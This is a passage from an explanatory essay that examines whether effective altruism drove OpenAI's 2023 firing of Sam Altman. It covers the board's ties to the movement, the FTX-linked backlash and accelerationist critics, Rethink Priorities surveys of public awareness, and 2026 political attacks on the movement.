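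Toner had once worked for an organisation whose head had family at Anthropic, which was a fair reason to ask whether she could judge a merger impartially. But these links do not show that Karnofsky or the Amodeis knew about the firing in advance, or that Toner stood to gain from Anthropic's success. Eddy also asked whether Karnofsky himself was associated with Anthropic, but Karnofsky joined it more than a year after the firing.

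### A plot, two votes or a shared fear

The directors had no one ready to run OpenAI after the firing, though effective altruists would have needed such a person if they had planned it to take control of the company. The directors appointed Murati, who soon wanted Altman back, and then had to find Shear over a weekend. Sutskever said that the discussions with Anthropic came after the firing and that he had heard nothing definite about any other approach. Toner and McCauley may have talked privately with people in the movement beforehand, but the testimony contains no evidence that they did, and a plot would still have depended on Sutskever and D'Angelo.

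The firing did need the votes of the two EA-linked directors, but it needed the other two votes just as much. The movement made the difference only if Altman would have kept his job with directors who had no ties to it in Toner's and McCauley's seats. That would have required just one of the replacements to read the same memo and decide to keep him. D'Angelo's vote is the best available guide to what such directors might have done, because he had no known role in effective altruism. He voted to dismiss Altman.

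The movement may have influenced the decision more subtly, because people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe have more reason to worry about a dishonest chief executive. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's control over the commercial company were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety were going to get "a lot higher". Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, because there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. Directors who cannot test a model themselves depend on the company's leaders to tell them about its risks. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors saw the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted in a role that "entrusted him with the future of humanity".

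This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. Even without a particular dangerous product in mind, the directors could have thought that OpenAI, more than other companies, needed a chief executive who told them the truth. This is the most plausible way that ideas common in effective altruism affected the decision. But Sutskever, who did not belong to the movement, had the same fears, and as far as is known, he had wanted Altman gone for longer than anyone else on the board.

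## How did the firing become a backlash against effective altruism?

Within days, investors and columnists were blaming effective altruism for Altman's dismissal, long before the public could read any of the evidence Sutskever had given the board. People were receptive to the accusation for several reasons. A jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, of fraud earlier that month. A rival movement was urging the industry to build AI as fast as it could. The board also said so little about its reasons that people had to guess at them.

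### FTX and the movement's reputation

Bankman-Fried, who had publicly promoted effective altruism, ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In his Fortune column on the OpenAI firing, Roberts wrote that this professed devotion had turned out to be "flimflam to justify robbing people". The technology newsletter Platformer wrote in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, its account of the firing, that the movement's reputation had "cratered" the year before.

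Roberts noted that celebrated startups run by men named Sam had fallen into crisis in two successive Novembers, first FTX and then OpenAI. He treated the names and dates as a coincidence but saw the link to effective altruism as a real overlap, though a more complicated one at OpenAI.

*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, pointed out that effective altruists had acted in nearly opposite ways in the Bankman-Fried and Altman cases. In April 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out because they thought he was dishonest and reckless. Many of them were sympathetic to effective altruism. They lacked the power to remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism. He remained a trustee of its US branch until 2019.

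OpenAI's directors had the power to remove a founder, which Alameda's employees had lacked, and they used it. Effective altruism was therefore attacked first for its closeness to Sam Bankman-Fried, a dishonest founder, and then for helping to remove Altman, whom colleagues had accused of dishonesty. The two complaints are consistent if both are really about poor judgement, and Semafor made roughly that charge the week after the firing.

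### Accelerationists and an unexplained dismissal

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose, mostly online movement whose supporters want companies to develop AI as quickly as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism. *I love you all (except for you)*, an article in the Australian business publication Capital Brief, presented the fight over OpenAI as the product of a split between these two philosophies.

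Mathew Ingram used the word "accelerationists" more broadly in the Columbia Journalism Review article *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), to mean people who expect AI to do mostly good and want society to help it along. He named Yann LeCun, then a leading researcher at Meta, as the head of this school of thought. Some critics of AI caution also argued that if governments come to believe that only a few large companies can handle AI safely, they may write rules that protect those companies from competition.

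The supposed contest between the two camps made it easy to read the firing as a dispute over how fast to build AI, because Altman was raising money to build it faster and Toner studied its risks. That reading fit some of the facts poorly, since Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and Toner later denied that the directors had wanted to slow the company down.

When the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, they could have challenged this reading by giving an example, but they gave none. Ingram described one of the other theories that circulated. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, suggested that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star") had contributed to the firing. It apparently allowed OpenAI's system to do basic mathematics without outside help, which some observers considered a step towards AGI. Other sources soon cast doubt on both the size of the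 advance and its connection with Altman's removal.

The ideological theory lasted longer. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* asked what could have justified the dismissal if there had been no misconduct, and why the board had offered such a "flimsy pretext". Its answer was AI doomerism. The argument depends on there having been no misconduct, but the directors did believe that Altman had misled them. The public, however, could not read Sutskever's secret memo but could look up where Toner and McCauley had worked.

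OpenAI's employees made the theory easier to believe when their letter demanding Altman's return publicised the board's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Ingram added his own explanation, that a company that no longer existed could not build a dangerous AI. This made the board's remark, which was about a charity's legal purpose, sound like the view of people who wanted to stop AI.

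### What investors and the press said

The investor Vinod Khosla made one of the harshest attacks in an opinion column for The Information, published while Altman was still out. Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for possibly delaying enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title at CSET as the sort that makes people wrongly think they understand how new companies work.

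Khosla described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so he had money at stake. He ascribed effective altruism to the whole board, not only to Toner and McCauley. His main argument, though, was that the best companies are led by their founders and that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm. That argument would count against almost any board that dismissed a founder, whatever its members believed.

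According to Roberts, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an accelerationist insult for people who want to slow AI down. Armstrong's remark was conditional, and he offered no evidence that the firing was an ideological coup.

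His $80 billion was close to the $86 billion valuation at which OpenAI's employees had been due to sell shares before the firing derailed the sale. Staff and investors therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of effective altruism. An ideological explanation also suited their campaign better than a dispute over Altman's honesty, because it called the directors' character into question rather than his.

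Journalists differed in how readily they blamed effective altruism. Roberts quoted the technology writer James Ball, who began a critique of OpenAI's management structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Roberts himself thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but he called it a safe bet that the affair would make effective altruism even less popular.

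Alongside its reporting on the directors' backgrounds, Semafor wrote that the affair had revealed a "strange detachment from practical expertise", and that effective altruists seemed to do better on message boards than in boardrooms. It cited Bankman-Fried as one example. Lovely's newsletter objected that Semafor had not disclosed its own connection with him. He had supplied $10 million of the $25 million that Semafor raised before its launch, which made him its largest outside investor at the time. Semafor should have told its readers this, though the omission doesn't make its criticism wrong.

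Some commentators who repeated such reporting drew much stronger conclusions from it. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), an opinion piece in the British online magazine Spiked, cited The Wall Street Journal's observation that some effective altruists live together or have started businesses together. It also mentioned Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, whose name it got wrong, and concluded that it was "no overstatement" to call the movement a cult. It compared effective altruists with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Shared houses and marriages are good reasons to ask about conflicts of interest, as they were with the 2017 grant, but they are common among colleagues in many small fields and don't show that anyone took orders.

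In the Columbia Journalism Review, Ingram concluded that people who wanted faster AI research appeared to have won, since Toner and Sutskever, whom he counted among the strongest advocates of caution, had left the board. He quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it". Later testimony gives little support to Evans's assumption about the motive, but his prediction about the result does not depend on it.

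Some writers who disliked the outcome blamed Altman's supporters instead. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI and that the nonprofit board answered to Altman in practice. It agreed that the directors had handled the dismissal badly but treated a company devoted to growth at all costs as the greater concern.

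### Replies and self-criticism within the movement

Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, also thought the affair had shown who held power at OpenAI. "On paper, the board had the power, that's how Sam Altman presented it," he said in remarks carried by DailyAI, a news site. In practice, he thought, a very large amount of it rested with Altman himself, OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. This was a reply to people who saw the firing as proof of the movement's influence, because directors who could be forced out within five days had much less influence than their votes suggested.

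Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to organisations linked to effective altruism, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He thought the world should not rely on them. He was criticising voluntary safeguards, though his remark could be mistaken for a donor turning against the movement. People who fear AI could conclude from it that governments should regulate the technology.

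Lovely's newsletter gave the fullest defence of effective altruism, calling it "a stretch" to blame the movement in the first place. Two of the four board members who voted to fire Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, were senior executives at companies worth billions that they had helped to found. Lovely argued that if inexperience and isolation caused the firing, Toner and McCauley must have passed these failings on to two of the most experienced people in the industry. This is a good argument against the claim that the movement's culture explains the decision, but a weaker defence of how the board behaved afterwards, because experienced people can also plan badly.

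The same article also argued that effective altruists needed more respect for experience and more contact with the wider world, and that they put too much faith in exceptional individuals. Their heroes include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who overrode a false alarm of a nuclear attack, and Norman Borlaug, whose crops helped feed billions. Unless a movement builds strong institutions to check the power of the individuals it trusts, it has to judge their character perfectly.

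This criticism fits FTX, which had almost no institutional safeguards. OpenAI is a harder case, because its charity was designed to restrain its chief executive and failed to do so. The article argued that the structure could not withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion. In its view, effective altruists had overestimated the value of a legal right to dismiss someone because they had paid too little attention to who holds money and power.

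Altman's return also strengthened Hoffman's old complaint about the 2017 grant, because OpenAI kept the benefit of Open Philanthropy's endorsement while people with ties to effective altruism lost their votes on its board.

### What the surveys found

Surveys taken before and after November 2023 might show whether the firing damaged effective altruism's standing with the general public. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works closely with effective altruist organisations, ran the most useful ones. Its *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people, weighted to represent the US population. Later surveys repeated the question before and after the firing.

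The main difficulty in measuring awareness of effective altruism is that some people claim to recognise terms they have never heard. In the later surveys, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who claimed to know effective altruism to explain it, and graded their answers by two standards. A vague reference to its ideas met the looser standard, while the stricter one required a clear reference to a core idea, or to a person or scandal associated with the movement.

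| When | US adults surveyed | Said they had heard of EA | Met the looser standard | Met the strictest standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | Not stated | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

The October 2023 figures come from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which Rethink Priorities wrote to dispute a YouGov poll of 1,000 people. YouGov had found that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, and that 81% of those people approved of it. Rethink Priorities thought the 22% figure was far too high. In its own October survey, taken about six weeks before the firing, it estimated awareness at between 1.7% and 4.4% by the looser standard. A small change from such a low level would be hard to detect, but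 the later surveys show no sign that the firing made effective altruism widely known.

Opinion among those few people is harder to measure. *Pulse 2024*, which covers the first of these surveys after the firing, reports that 51% of people who met the strict standard viewed effective altruism positively and 38% viewed it negatively. Only 39 people met that standard, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. Nine respondents mentioned FTX when they explained the term. All nine viewed effective altruism negatively, and they made up more than half of those with a negative view.

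The nine may make FTX seem more important than it was, because mentioning the scandal was enough to meet the strict standard for knowledge of effective altruism, while someone who disliked the movement for another reason had to show that knowledge in some other way. An earlier review, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, found a smaller effect among students. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

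In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of people aware of effective altruism viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Among people who met the strict standard, those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so FTX may not explain the whole gap. Rethink Priorities had found the same pattern before the firing, so the firing cannot have created it.

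Bankman-Fried was also still slightly better known than Altman in early 2025, when 20% of Americans said they had heard of him and 18% had heard of Altman. People who had heard of Altman did not necessarily know that he had been fired, let alone which directors had voted against him. The surveys were not designed to separate the firing's effect from that of FTX, but FTX is much more likely to have shaped public opinion.

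Among people who had never heard of effective altruism, Rethink Priorities found that the share responding positively to a short description of it fell from 64% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The fall was steeper among Republicans (59% to 50%) than among Democrats (73% to 67%). Most of the change was towards neutral answers, and the share of negative answers fell from 9% to 7%. Neither scandal is an obvious cause, since these people did not recognize the movement's name.

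National surveys can miss a backlash within a small group, and the angriest reactions in 2023 came from investors, founders and technology writers. When a reader of *Pulse 2024* suggested surveying people in technology and policy instead, Rethink Priorities agreed that this would be valuable but said it would need a separate survey. Awareness of effective altruism is much higher in some such circles. Rethink Priorities' work at elite American universities suggested that average awareness there was perhaps more than 10%. The damage that Roberts predicted may therefore have been real among people with influence over AI, even though most Americans never noticed it.

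### The label in the politics of 2026

An essay in The New Atlantis concluded from the headlines that effective altruism had "fallen from grace". Its examples included Bankman-Fried's fraud and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research whom the essay counts among the movement's leaders. In the article, published in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for global limits on AI that governments could enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres. So some people already associated the movement with stopping AI eight months before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

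Senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of fears about AI. Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

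This campaign was not necessarily a continuation of the 2023 backlash, though the accusation is similar. Its reported themes were predictions of AI "doom" and Anthropic's conduct, neither of which depends on OpenAI's old board. FTX explains the choice of label at least as well as the firing does. The conservative commentator David Strom openly relied on FTX in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026). An administration that wants faster AI development also has reason to attack people who warn against it, even without a scandal.

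Khosla had accused effective altruists of holding the AI industry back, but some opponents of the AI companies made the opposite complaint. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to those companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. This objection is closer to Hoffman's than to Khosla's.
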